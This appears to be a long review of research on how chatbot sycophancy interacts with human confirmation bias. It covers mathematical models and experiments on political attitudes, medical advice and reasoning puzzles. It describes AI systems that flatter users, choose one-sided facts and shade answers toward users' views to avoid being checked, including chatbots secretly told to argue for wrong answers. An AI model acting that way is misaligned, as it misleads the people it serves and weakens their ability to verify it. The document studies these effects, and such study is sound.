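|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, in items | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | Smaller: 3.5 against 4 |
| Probability | 50% | 69.2% | 80.5% | Smaller: 30.5 points against 38.5 |
| Odds | 1 | 2.25 | 4.13 | Larger: a rise of 3.13 against 2.5 |
| Acts if at least 75% sure | No | No | Yes | Only both together matter |

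The readers do not change from row to row. Someone who would sign a contract at 75% confidence would not sign under either bias alone, but would sign under both. If 65% were enough, either bias alone would lead them to sign, and adding the other would make no difference. A finding that the biases compound therefore means little unless the researcher names the scale.

The example also assumes a naive reader. An informed reader, like the one modeled in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, subtracts the tilt they expect. A fair reader who expected a tilt of two items would stay at 50%. A biased reader who subtracted the same two items would end at a net 1.5 items, or 64.8%, slightly better than the 69.2% they reach with a neutral chatbot. The biases partly cancel here because the reader corrects for the whole tilt and has fewer contrary items left to discount. However, this result requires an unusual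 reader who knows the exact size of the chatbot's bias but is unaware of their own.

### When the joint effect is larger than the sum

Suppose the sycophantic chatbot voices *x* more supporting items and *y* fewer contrary items than a neutral one, and the reader gives supporting items weight *u* and contrary items weight *w*. In log-odds, the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects is

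$$(u-1)\,x-(1-w)\,y$$

In the example, *u* = 1, *w* = 0.5 and *x* = *y* = 1, which gives −0.5. The result becomes positive if the reader inflates support instead of discounting objections. With *u* = 1.5 and *w* = 1, each bias alone still takes the reader to 69.2%, but the two together add up to 4.5 items, or 86.1%, because the sycophantic chatbot supplies extra support for the reader to inflate. If the reader does both, with *u* = 1.5 and *w* = 0.5, the two terms cancel and the effects simply add.

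It is hard to tell from data which kind of reader is more common. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a partner's agreement raised people's confidence more than disagreement lowered it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* analyses about 5,000 chatbot conversations and measures the gap between the choices of people who started on opposite sides. Each supporting point the chatbot raised was associated with a gap 0.319 standard deviations wider, and each opposing point with a gap 0.239 narrower. These are correlations, and the difference between them could be chance (p = 0.09). Taken at face value, they suggest that an opposing point counts for about three quarters as much as a supporting one, but either inflated support or discounted opposition could produce that ratio, and the two have opposite implications for the joint effect.

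The chatbot's wording could matter too. Rabin and Schrag think people misread evidence mainly when it is ambiguous, and are less likely to misread something like the answers to a multiple-choice test. A sycophantic chatbot might put an objection so gently that a hopeful reader takes it for encouragement. In the example, the joint effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects if the biased reader gives these softened objections less than one third of their proper weight.

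Repeated rounds can have the same result. Suppose a second round has twenty new items, and the sycophantic chatbot now voices six supporting items and two contrary ones to any reader who is more than 75% sure. Over the two rounds, either bias alone moves the reader by 4 items. With both, the reader is 80.5% sure after the first round, so the second adds 6 − 1 = 5 items, for a total of 8.5. This exceeds the 8 items from adding the two separate effects, because the reader's bias made the chatbot more sycophantic.

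Over a long conversation, the difference can be one of kind. Rabin and Schrag's reader can be joined to a chatbot like the one that Chandra and colleagues simulated, which replies sycophantically with probability π and otherwise reports a fact that favours the truth 60% of the time. For simplicity, let the reader always state the answer they lean towards, and let the chatbot be impartial when the reader has no leaning. Someone who leans towards the falsehood then takes in a contrary fact only if the chatbot is impartial, the fact favours the truth and the reader reads it correctly. The probability of all three is

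$$0.6\,(1-\pi)(1-q)$$

If this is above one half, every false belief eventually collapses. If it is below, some last forever. Either bias alone has to exceed one sixth to cross that line. At π = 0.1 and *q* = 0.1, neither does any lasting harm by itself, but together they reduce the probability to 0.486. Rabin and Schrag's formula then gives the share of initially undecided readers who end up certain of the falsehood:

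| Value of π, *q* or both | One bias alone | Both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 6.5% |
| 0.25 | 17.5% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 33.7% | 38.2% |

The two biases compound when both are mild, but when one is already severe the other can add little, because the share cannot exceed 40%, the chance that the first fact is misleading. An experiment with a very sycophantic chatbot could therefore find almost no interaction even if the interaction was large at ordinary levels of sycophancy.

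π and *q* play identical parts in the formula, because a supportive reply in place of a contrary one has the same effect on a naive reader as a contrary reply that they misread. The remedies differ. A reader can notice how often a chatbot agrees with them and allow for it, but Rabin and Schrag's reader has no way to notice their own misreading.

### Two stable beliefs

Ghosh and colleagues reach a similar picture by a different route, treating belief as something that moves continuously under competing pressures. Let *H* be the log-odds of the delusional belief. When the reader has no prior tilt either way, their equation becomes

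$$\frac{dH}{dt}=aH-2r\sinh H$$

The first term is the feedback from the conversation, and the second pulls the reader back towards indecision, at 50%, at a rate set by *r*. If *a* is less than 2*r*, the pull is stronger and the reader returns to 50%. If *a* is greater than 2*r*, the 50% point becomes unstable, and the reader settles into one of two opposite beliefs, depending on which way they first happened to lean.

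Crossing the threshold does not make a reader delusional. With feedback 10% above it, the reader's belief settles at only 68% confidence in one answer or the other, and with feedback at twice the threshold, it settles at 90%. The pull back grows so steeply with confidence that holding a reader at 99% takes feedback nearly eleven times the threshold. Ghosh and colleagues chose these shapes for convenience and did not fit them to any data, so the numbers are not estimates of how confident real people would become.

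The way they include the reader is a bigger problem. Because *a* is the chatbot's echoing multiplied by the reader's fondness for flattery, nobody in their model can get stuck if the chatbot never echoes. But Rabin and Schrag's reader can become certain of a falsehood even when the source is impartial. The reader's factor also combines enjoying flattery with failing to recognise it, though the readers that Batista and Griffiths analysed could go wrong just by failing to recognise it.

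### Checking only the surprising answers

The calculations above take the chatbot's sycophancy as given. Cheng and Reshidi show how readers could cause it. People may show confirmation bias in what they scrutinise, accepting an answer that matches their expectations and looking more closely at one that doesn't. If they do, a company that wants its chatbot to look reliable can gain by slanting answers towards readers' views, even though it does not benefit directly from agreement.

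The company advertises how accurate its chatbot is, perhaps with a mathematics score. A reader with a question about taxes or building work doesn't know whether the chatbot is equally accurate there. The answers are estimates on a numerical scale, and the reader and the chatbot start from the same prior estimate. An honest chatbot moves from that estimate towards its evidence, and moves further when the evidence is better. So an accurate chatbot's honest answers tend to be both closer to the truth and further from what the reader expected.

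The company chooses in advance, perhaps through training, a rule that turns a weaker chatbot's honest estimates into answers. The reader knows the rule but not whether the chatbot is the weaker one or as good as advertised. They judge this from the answer and, if they check it, from the truth, which checking always reveals. The company wants the reader to be as confident as possible that the chatbot is as good as advertised.

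If nobody checks the chatbot's answers, the company benefits from exaggerating them. Readers take bold answers as a sign of an accurate chatbot, so the company moves its weaker chatbot's estimates further from what the reader expects. In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, a chatbot of the advertised quality would move 97% of the way from the prior estimate to its evidence, while the weaker one would move only 30%. If a homeowner expects a new roof to cost $10,000 and the weaker chatbot's honest estimate is $12,000, the best answer for the company without checking is about $13,600.

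Checking at a uniform rate reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. If the homeowner checks a quarter of all answers, whatever they are, the company's best answer is about $12,380, and if they check every answer it is still about $12,120. To see why, it helps to write out what the company loses by a given rule:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_H)+D_0\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha]+\frac{1}{2v_H}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,(r-T)^2\big]$$

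The first term measures how much the spread of the chatbot's answers, *Q*, differs from that of an accurate chatbot, *P<sub>H</sub>*. The second is the damage that checks do even to honest answers, because a weaker chatbot's honest answers tend to miss by more. Here α is the probability of a check, and *D*<sub>0</sub> is the average damage per check. The third is the extra damage when a check exposes a distortion, where *T* is the distance from the reader's expectation to the honest estimate, *r* is the distance from that expectation to the answer given, and *v<sub>H</sub>* is the uncertainty that an accurate chatbot would still have.

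Under uniform checking, the company's choices don't affect the second term. A slight stretch improves the first term in proportion to the size of the stretch, but worsens the third in proportion to the square of that size, so a small enough stretch always leaves the company better off.

If the reader checks surprising answers more often, the company can also reduce the second term by moving answers towards what the reader expects. A slight move again adds little distortion. If checking rises steeply enough with surprise, the reduction in the second term outweighs the benefit of looking bold, and the company shades its answers towards the reader's view. In the numerical example, the chance of a check rises from zero for an answer that matches the reader's expectation to 25% for one far from it. The best rule then shades about 85% of the chatbot's estimates and exaggerates the most surprising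 ones, for which the chance of a check has levelled off. Honest reporting is not the best rule under any pattern of checking.

The 85% figure depends on the chatbot being far less accurate than advertised. With these numbers, one check of an honest answer cuts the odds that the chatbot is as good as advertised by a factor of nearly 15,000 on average (in log terms), so the company has a very strong incentive to avoid checks. Sycophancy declines as the chatbot's accuracy on a topic approaches the advertised level. It also declines as accuracy falls towards zero, because a very poor chatbot's honest answers are all close to what the reader expects, and the company has to spread them out to make the chatbot look credible.

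In the theory, sycophancy eventually becomes more common if advertised accuracy rises while accuracy on the topic stays the same. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compares roughly 100 language models and finds no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, although advertised abilities rose a great deal over that period. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since accuracy on everyday topics presumably rose too.

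Two other assumptions limit what we can conclude about real readers. First, the exaggeration result requires answers on a scale. Cheng and Reshidi note that for questions with two possible answers, Gentzkow and Shapiro found in 2006 that a poorly informed source looks better by conforming to what its audience expects, even without selective checking. Second, the reader in Cheng and Reshidi's analysis knows the company's rule, and could recover the honest estimate from a shaded answer if they knew which chatbot they had. The analysis therefore shows that answers would be sycophantic, but it doesn't show that readers would end up wrong.

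A naive reader has no such protection. Suppose the chatbot shades the $12,000 estimate to $11,000, and a reader with confirmation bias who starts at $10,000 moves only halfway to that figure. They end at $10,500, which loses three quarters of the correction. The two losses multiply again, but here the reader's habit of checking helped create the chatbot's filter. If the company sets one rule for everybody, readers who check evenly also get the shaded answers.

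In this setting, a surprising answer is more likely to come from an accurate chatbot, so a reader who only wants a good estimate gains less by checking it than by checking an unsurprising one. Cheng and Reshidi show that checking surprising answers more still makes sense if the stakes rise fast enough with surprise, for instance when an employee gets the blame for an error only if it led them to depart from the usual practice.

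It is uncertain whether people have this habit. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, on average, that they check a chatbot's answers only when something seems obviously false. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, found that checking depended mainly on the person. Some participants tended to check and others tended not to, regardless of the context. Neither study measured how checking changes with the distance between an answer and the reader's prior belief, which is what the theory depends on. If each person checked at their own fixed rate, the average rate would be the same for every answer, and Cheng and Reshidi's analysis would predict exaggeration instead of sycophancy.

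## Experiments on how people treat advice that confirms or contradicts them

The weight that readers give to contrary evidence is an assumption in the mathematical models, but experimenters can measure it by controlling which advice people see and recording what they do with it. None of the advisers in the experiments below changes its answer to suit the reader, so the results measure the reader's bias rather than the AI's sycophancy.

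Psychologists have long studied advice by asking a person for an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate and then asking for a final one. People usually give their own opinion too much weight, so they move only part of the way towards advice that is better than their first guess.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found the same with advice from an AI. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then labelled the face "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% for 61.8% of the photographs, and their final answers for 66.2%. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so copying it would have raised their accuracy by 14.5 percentage points, but it rose by only 4.4. Participants kept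 their first answer in 78.6% of cases.

Agreement can affect people's confidence even when it barely changes their answer. In the earlier research that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues review, people became more confident in their own numerical estimate when advice was close to it. They also gained confidence from several agreeing opinions that merely repeated one another, and they discounted independent opinions that conflicted, although those contained more information.

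### What an unbiased reader would do

An adviser's agreement is often good evidence, so keeping an answer after receiving it is not in itself a bias. Suppose a reader choosing among three diagnoses is right 60% of the time, and an AI is right 75% of the time. Their errors are independent, and each wrong diagnosis is equally likely. When the two agree, they are right 90% of the time, so the reader should keep the diagnosis and become much more confident in it. When they disagree, the reader is right 30% of the time and the AI 60%, so the reader should switch to the AI's diagnosis with 60% confidence, the same confidence they initially had in their own.

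An unbiased reader's confidence would therefore rise by 30 points after agreement and stay the same after contradiction. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found a similar pattern in their self-diagnosis experiment and took it as a sign of confirmation bias. The people who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction are better evidence of bias. If the AI in the example were right only 55% of the time, an unbiased reader would be correct to keep the original diagnosis after a contradiction. Their confidence should then rise by about 19 points after agreement and fall by about 13 after contradiction. In the experiment, people who kept their diagnosis lost less than half as much confidence as people gained after agreement. That suggests some real preference for agreement, though its size is hard to estimate without knowing how accurate people thought the AI was.

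The same experiment shows that contradiction often changes people's minds, as participants switched 45.7% of the time when contradicted. They took an average of 6.0 seconds to decide after contradiction, compared with 2.7 after agreement, so they do not seem to have dismissed the contradiction without thought. Whether the AI had a human-like or a machine-like voice made no detectable difference. An adviser that never contradicted the participants would have given them none of these contrary recommendations to consider. However, people may be more stubborn about their own symptoms than about an imaginary patient's, and these participants were only moderately confident to begin with.

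Kovach and colleagues found that people changed their answers the most when they were already sure, although confirmation bias might be expected to be strongest then. When participants had given a face at most a 10% chance of being over 21 and the AI labelled it over 21, their average answer rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. This was an overreaction by the standard of Bayes' rule, which would have raised it to about 7% given the AI's error rates. When they had started between 40% and 50%, they underreacted. Their average answer rose by only about 8 points, while Bayes' rule would raise an answer of 45% to about 69%.

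The standard may be unfair to the people who were sure, because it treats their 2.5% as justified. People whose first answers are right only 62% of the time probably should not be so certain about a stranger's age, so a big change may be a sensible correction of overconfidence. The average stayed below 50%, so an experimenter who recorded only a choice between "over" and "under" would have missed much of this movement.

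Agreement had almost no effect in this experiment. Participants who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 changed their answer by less than one point on average when the AI agreed. In the self-diagnosis experiment, agreement raised confidence a great deal, but the AI there gave reasons for its diagnosis, whereas the age labels came without any. Kovach and colleagues also paid for accurate probabilities and reminded people that they did not have to change their answer. It is unclear which of these differences matters.

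### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reader may already hold a stereotype about the person the advice concerns. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran three Dutch experiments to test whether people selectively follow advice that matches such stereotypes. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers described the score as 95% accurate and attributed it either to an algorithm or to human consultants.

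The two sources always conflicted. One teacher had the lowest score, a 4, but the personnel officer gave a different teacher the worst written assessment. To follow the score, participants had to dismiss a teacher whom the officer preferred to another.

In the first study, with 605 members of the public, only 11.5% followed the score when it came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. Participants therefore did not defer more to the algorithm.

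The second study had 904 participants, and the researchers tested for selective adherence among the 792 of Dutch descent. For about half of these, the lowest-scoring teacher had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background, who often face negative stereotypes. For the rest, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames. Participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher in 12.3% of cases when the name was Moroccan and in 8.6% when it was Dutch.

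The third study repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, 1,203 of them of Dutch descent, and found the opposite. They dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher in 5.0% of cases when the name was Moroccan and in 8.3% when it was Dutch. The results also differed according to where the score came from:

| Share who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher | Dutch name | Moroccan name | Difference (points) |
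|---|---|---|---|
| Public, score from algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | +1.0 |
| Public, score from consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% | +6.7 |
| Civil servants, score from algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% | −3.2 |
| Civil servants, score from consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% | −3.6 |

The second study provides weak evidence for selective adherence. The overall difference is statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc justify by having predicted the direction in advance, but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). Nearly all of the difference comes from people who thought consultants had produced the score, so the study offers little direct evidence that stereotypes matter when the advice comes from an algorithm. It also does not show that they matter less with an algorithm than with consultants, because the gap between the two sources could be chance (p = 0.147).

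The design also gave the Moroccan name only to the teacher with the lowest score, so participants may have been more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever the score. To separate this from selective adherence, the experiment would have to show some participants the Moroccan name with a good score.

Research on criminal risk scores comes closer to separating the two. In 2019 experiments summarised by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, Green and Chen compared people's predictions of reoffending with and without an algorithm's score. People followed the score more closely when it predicted a high risk for a black defendant or a low risk for a white one.

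Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' results mainly to a scandal over childcare benefits. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm that flagged claims for checking partly by nationality, and officials had wrongly accused many families of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a few weeks before the survey. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

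The data can only partly test this explanation. Overall, the civil servants followed advice from the algorithm less often than advice from consultants (4.8% against 8.6%). Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could be due to chance. This fits the idea that the scandal made people distrust algorithms. But distrust of algorithms doesn't explain why the civil servants were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher even when the score came from consultants.

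The scandal may have made the civil servants more alert to discrimination in general, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc believe. They may also have wanted to look fair in a survey run by a panel with links to the government, or they may differ from the public in some other way. The researchers did not survey civil servants before the scandal, so they cannot tell these explanations apart.

### Experts who make the same mistake as the AI

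Professional training does not seem to remove the preference for agreement. In an experiment by Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), described by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis from a written case, then saw a mock AI recommendation about the patient's care. They rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. According to Rosbach and colleagues, psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were especially sceptical of recommendations that differed from their view. That scepticism is a bias unless these psychologists really are more accurate than the AI.

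Rosbach and colleagues looked for false confirmation among experts. They recruited 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, and asked them to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. A mistake can matter because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains fewer tumour cells than the pathologist thought. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the estimates with help from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images.

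The first analysis covered cases where the final estimate was wrong by more than five percentage points and the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction. The closer an expert's first estimate was to the AI's, the closer the final estimate was too. For each extra percentage point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's.

This can happen without any confirmation bias. An expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI would leave 61% of the gap, however large it was, and would produce a coefficient of 0.61. Rosbach and colleagues recognise this, so they also compared cases in which the AI was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate with cases in which it was further away:

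| | AI within 15 points (78 cases) | AI further away (139 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Movement towards the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Judging by the weights, experts seem to have listened more to an AI that nearly agreed with them, but the two groups of cases aren't fully comparable. The researchers included close cases only if the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and they did not apply this condition to distant cases. Selecting cases partly by the final answer can change the weights even if experts treat both kinds of advice alike. When the expert's first estimate and the AI's are similar, it is also hard to tell which one the expert followed. The difference is much smaller on the more direct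 measure, how far the expert moved towards the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make confirmation bias worse. When they put a ten-second countdown on half of the images, the coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.56. They interpreted this as weaker confirmation bias, perhaps because automation bias outweighed it. But the fall means only that hurried experts moved further towards the AI, about 44% of the way instead of 35%. The direct measure of movement also rose, from 0.49 to 0.55. So the experts deferred more to the AI under time pressure, but this doesn't show that they favoured advice that agreed with them any less.

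False confirmation, in which an AI agrees with a wrong judgement, may account for a large share of the errors that remain when doctors use AI. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong judgement after the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors. Keeping those judgements may have been reasonable, since a second opinion had just supported them.

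Sycophancy would make such cases much more common. In the three-diagnosis example, the reader and an independent AI that is right 75% of the time choose the same wrong diagnosis in 5% of cases. With an AI that always agreed with the reader, this would happen in 40% of cases, which is how often the reader is wrong. The AI's agreement would give the reader no reason to be more confident, but a naive reader who treated it as independent would go from 60% to 90% sure.

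### Checking an answer after seeing it

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works to look for evidence elsewhere before accepting a model's answer. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each of a question's two possible answers, then read the model's answer and gave new probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave their last probabilities.

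The model was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. It answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. After their research, participants were right about 74% of the time, no better than if they had copied the model's answers.

Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer on average, even on the 12 questions the model had got wrong, though the increase was smaller than on the questions it had got right. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One wrote that they had found nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

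Finding no evidence against an answer supports it if the search would probably have found some had the answer been wrong. A layperson with 20 minutes to research a question about surgery can't count on that. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log-odds, and on that scale someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in a false answer. Participants' confidence rose, which suggests that they misjudged what they found. However, there were only 12 questions, and the model may have failed on them because the readily available sources are misleading, in which case a careful reader could have been misled too.

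Half of the participants also received six research questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer. The questions did not improve accuracy. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers and thought only 39% were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues call the result confirmation bias, but the belief that participants confirmed had come largely from the model. One participant said they leaned towards the AI's answer because it is right more often than not, which sounds more like automation bias. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about people who bring a firm opinion of their own. It suggests that someone who accepts a sycophantic answer and then looks it up may become more confident in it. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier for a layperson to find.

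People may also not consult the model about the things they are most wrong about. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a chatbot did better on difficult questions than people or the chatbot did alone. On factual questions, participants were right more often after short conversations than after long ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This strategy raises accuracy, but it doesn't correct mistakes people are confident about, because they don't ask the chatbot about those questions.

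### Learning how reliable an adviser is

The informed reader in Chandra and colleagues' simulation gradually learns how far to trust the chatbot. Participants in the age experiment, who went straight from one photograph to the next, showed little sign of such learning. How they responded to the AI did not change noticeably over 160 rounds.

Telling people how accurate the AI was did not help much either. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants the AI's overall accuracy, about 76%, and its accuracy for people over and under 21. These participants revised their answers much as the others did. They may not have absorbed the figures, since they later estimated the AI's overall accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among the other participants.

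Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested learning more directly. Participants answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth, it always contradicted the participant.

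The main comparison is of how often people gave in to the chatbot on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, this was a question they had felt unsure about, and the chatbot's answer could be right or wrong. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so giving in was always a mistake.

| Fifth question | Did participants learn the right answers along the way? | Gave in to a chatbot that had been right four times | Gave in to a chatbot that had been wrong four times |
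|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust a bad chatbot only if they found out the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could be chance. Even people who had just seen the chatbot fail four times gave in to it 61% of the time when they were unsure.

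Participants who did not learn the answers were still at least somewhat sensitive to the quality of the advice. On the first four questions of the third experiment, a chatbot that contradicted them persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. They seem to have judged each argument partly on its merits without drawing a lesson about the adviser. In the second experiment, they said afterwards that the good chatbot had made fewer errors than the bad one, although they had relied on both equally.

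Trust also seemed to start high and fall with bad experience, rather than build with good experience. In a fourth experiment, where participants did learn the answers, Jones and colleagues compared a chatbot with human advisers given the same task. On the first question, before either had a record, the chatbot persuaded 83% of the people it contradicted and the humans persuaded 50%.

These experiments, like the self-diagnosis study, suggest that people often accept advice that contradicts them once they hear it. The school-board participants resisted far more, perhaps because they had a written assessment that pointed the other way and because the score they were shown came without arguments. Jones and colleagues found that arguing makes a large difference. When the AI only stated which answer was correct, 17% of participants gave up an answer they were confident about, compared with 42%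 after a conversation. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, though the researchers did not vary it deliberately.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot agreed with participants on exactly two of the first four questions, whether it was a good or a bad adviser, so participants could not use the amount of agreement to tell which it was. The experiments therefore do not show whether people can recognise sycophancy from how often a chatbot agrees, as Chandra and colleagues' informed reader does.

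When agreement does vary, people may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people who never learned the right answers came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Choosing advisers this way is reasonable if a person's own answers are mostly right and the adviser forms its opinions independently, but it fails badly with a sycophant, because a sycophant's opinions depend on the person's own.

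If someone is right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, an independent adviser with 75% accuracy would agree with them 55% of the time, and a perfect adviser 60%. A fully sycophantic adviser would agree every time and seem the best of the three. Readers who knew their own accuracy could tell that agreement well above 60% was too much. But people often overrate themselves. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, participants got 49% of the initial questions right, about what guessing would produce, yet rated their confidence at 64 out of 100 on average. Readers like these would expect a good adviser to agree with them often and would have little reason to suspect one that always did.

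## Experiments that vary how much the model agrees

Several groups of researchers have studied sycophancy by building more and less agreeable versions of a chatbot and comparing the people who talked to each. Their results are mainly evidence about the model's filter, because the researchers did not manipulate participants' confirmation bias.

### Which examples the model chooses

Batista and Griffiths tested their mathematical prediction that examples chosen to fit a reader's guess raise the reader's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. They adapted a puzzle from a 1960 paper by Wason, who told people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to find it. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically try 8-10-12. The real rule was only that the numbers increase, so triples like this always passed, and people did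 not discover that their guess was too narrow.

In the new version, a chatbot (GPT-5.1-Chat) supplied the triples, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then did the same after each of two more triples from the chatbot, which came in five versions:

| How the chatbot chose its triples | Participants who found the rule |
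|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the participant guessed | 29.5% |
| Even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Its own choice, with instructions to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Its own choice, with no special instructions (the default) | 5.9% |

People who saw random triples did clearly better, finding the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. But only the comparison between triples that fitted the person's guess and triples that broke it isolates the effect of agreement, and that gap of 5.7 points could be chance (p = 0.143).

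The disconfirming triples may have been poor clues. Batista and Griffiths give 2-8-14 as an example for someone who guessed "increases by 2". It rules out that guess but still fits "goes up in equal steps" and "gets bigger". If the random triples came in random order, five out of six would not have been in ascending order, and any one of those would rule out all three guesses. Also, anyone who guessed correctly could not be given a disconfirming triple, because it would have to both break and obey the right rule. So the random triples may have worked best because they were varied, not because they contradicted people's guesses.

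Agreement had a much clearer effect on confidence. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the triples fitted their guess and fell by 15.8 when the triples did not fit it. Confidence fell by 56.8 points across everyone who saw random triples. Most of that group did not find the rule either, but they came to doubt their guess.

In the random group, 16.1% of people left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Those who left would probably have failed, so the random group's success rate may be too high. Even if all of them would have failed, the rate would still be about 25%, four times the default chatbot's. The fall in confidence is harder to correct, since nobody knows how those who left would have rated their last guess.

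It is less certain that the default chatbot was being sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths found that its effects were statistically equivalent to those of the confirming version, but their test allowed for differences of up to 11.9 percentage points in the discovery rate, which is twice the default chatbot's rate. A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that a chatbot that has seen 2-4-6 may offer 8-10-12 because it is the most typical continuation, and this triple would fit most people's guesses because those are typical too. The version instructed to validate people led twice as many of them to the rule as the default did. That difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that sycophancy made the default chatbot's triples unhelpful.

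Researchers could test which explanation is right by having the default chatbot choose its triples before the participant says anything. The harm to the participant is the same either way, but the remedy differs, because a model that agreed less would not necessarily offer more varied examples.

In Wason's puzzle, people misled themselves by testing only examples they expected to fit their guess. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, the chatbot chose the examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about that part of confirmation bias. It shows that poorly chosen examples can mislead people who did not choose them.

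### Facts and flattery

A sycophantic chatbot can give people one-sided evidence and tell them how right they are. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people to find out which of the two matters more.

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot validated their views on gun control, another questioned them, and a third discussed gun control without special instructions. A fourth, for comparison, talked about owning dogs and cats. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating version made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning version made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme.

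The version without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. The effects of a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic therefore may not carry over to the chatbot people normally use. The ordinary chatbot could still have a small effect, though. Even the deliberately sycophantic version moved people by less than three points, and an effect a third as large would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size.

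The third experiment tested whether facts or validation changed people's attitudes. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues split the validating and questioning chatbots into versions that gave facts and versions that only agreed or disagreed. They used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. When the chatbots gave facts, people who had talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked to the questioning one, but there was no difference when the chatbots gave no facts. The researchers conclude that one-sided facts drive the change in attitudes, while validation mainly makes the conversation more enjoyable.

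Two separate comparisons, one significant and one not, are weaker evidence for this than a direct test of whether facts widened the gap would be. But the conclusion fits the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot could mislead a naive reader by selecting true facts. It also means a developer could remove a chatbot's compliments and leave most of the problem in place.

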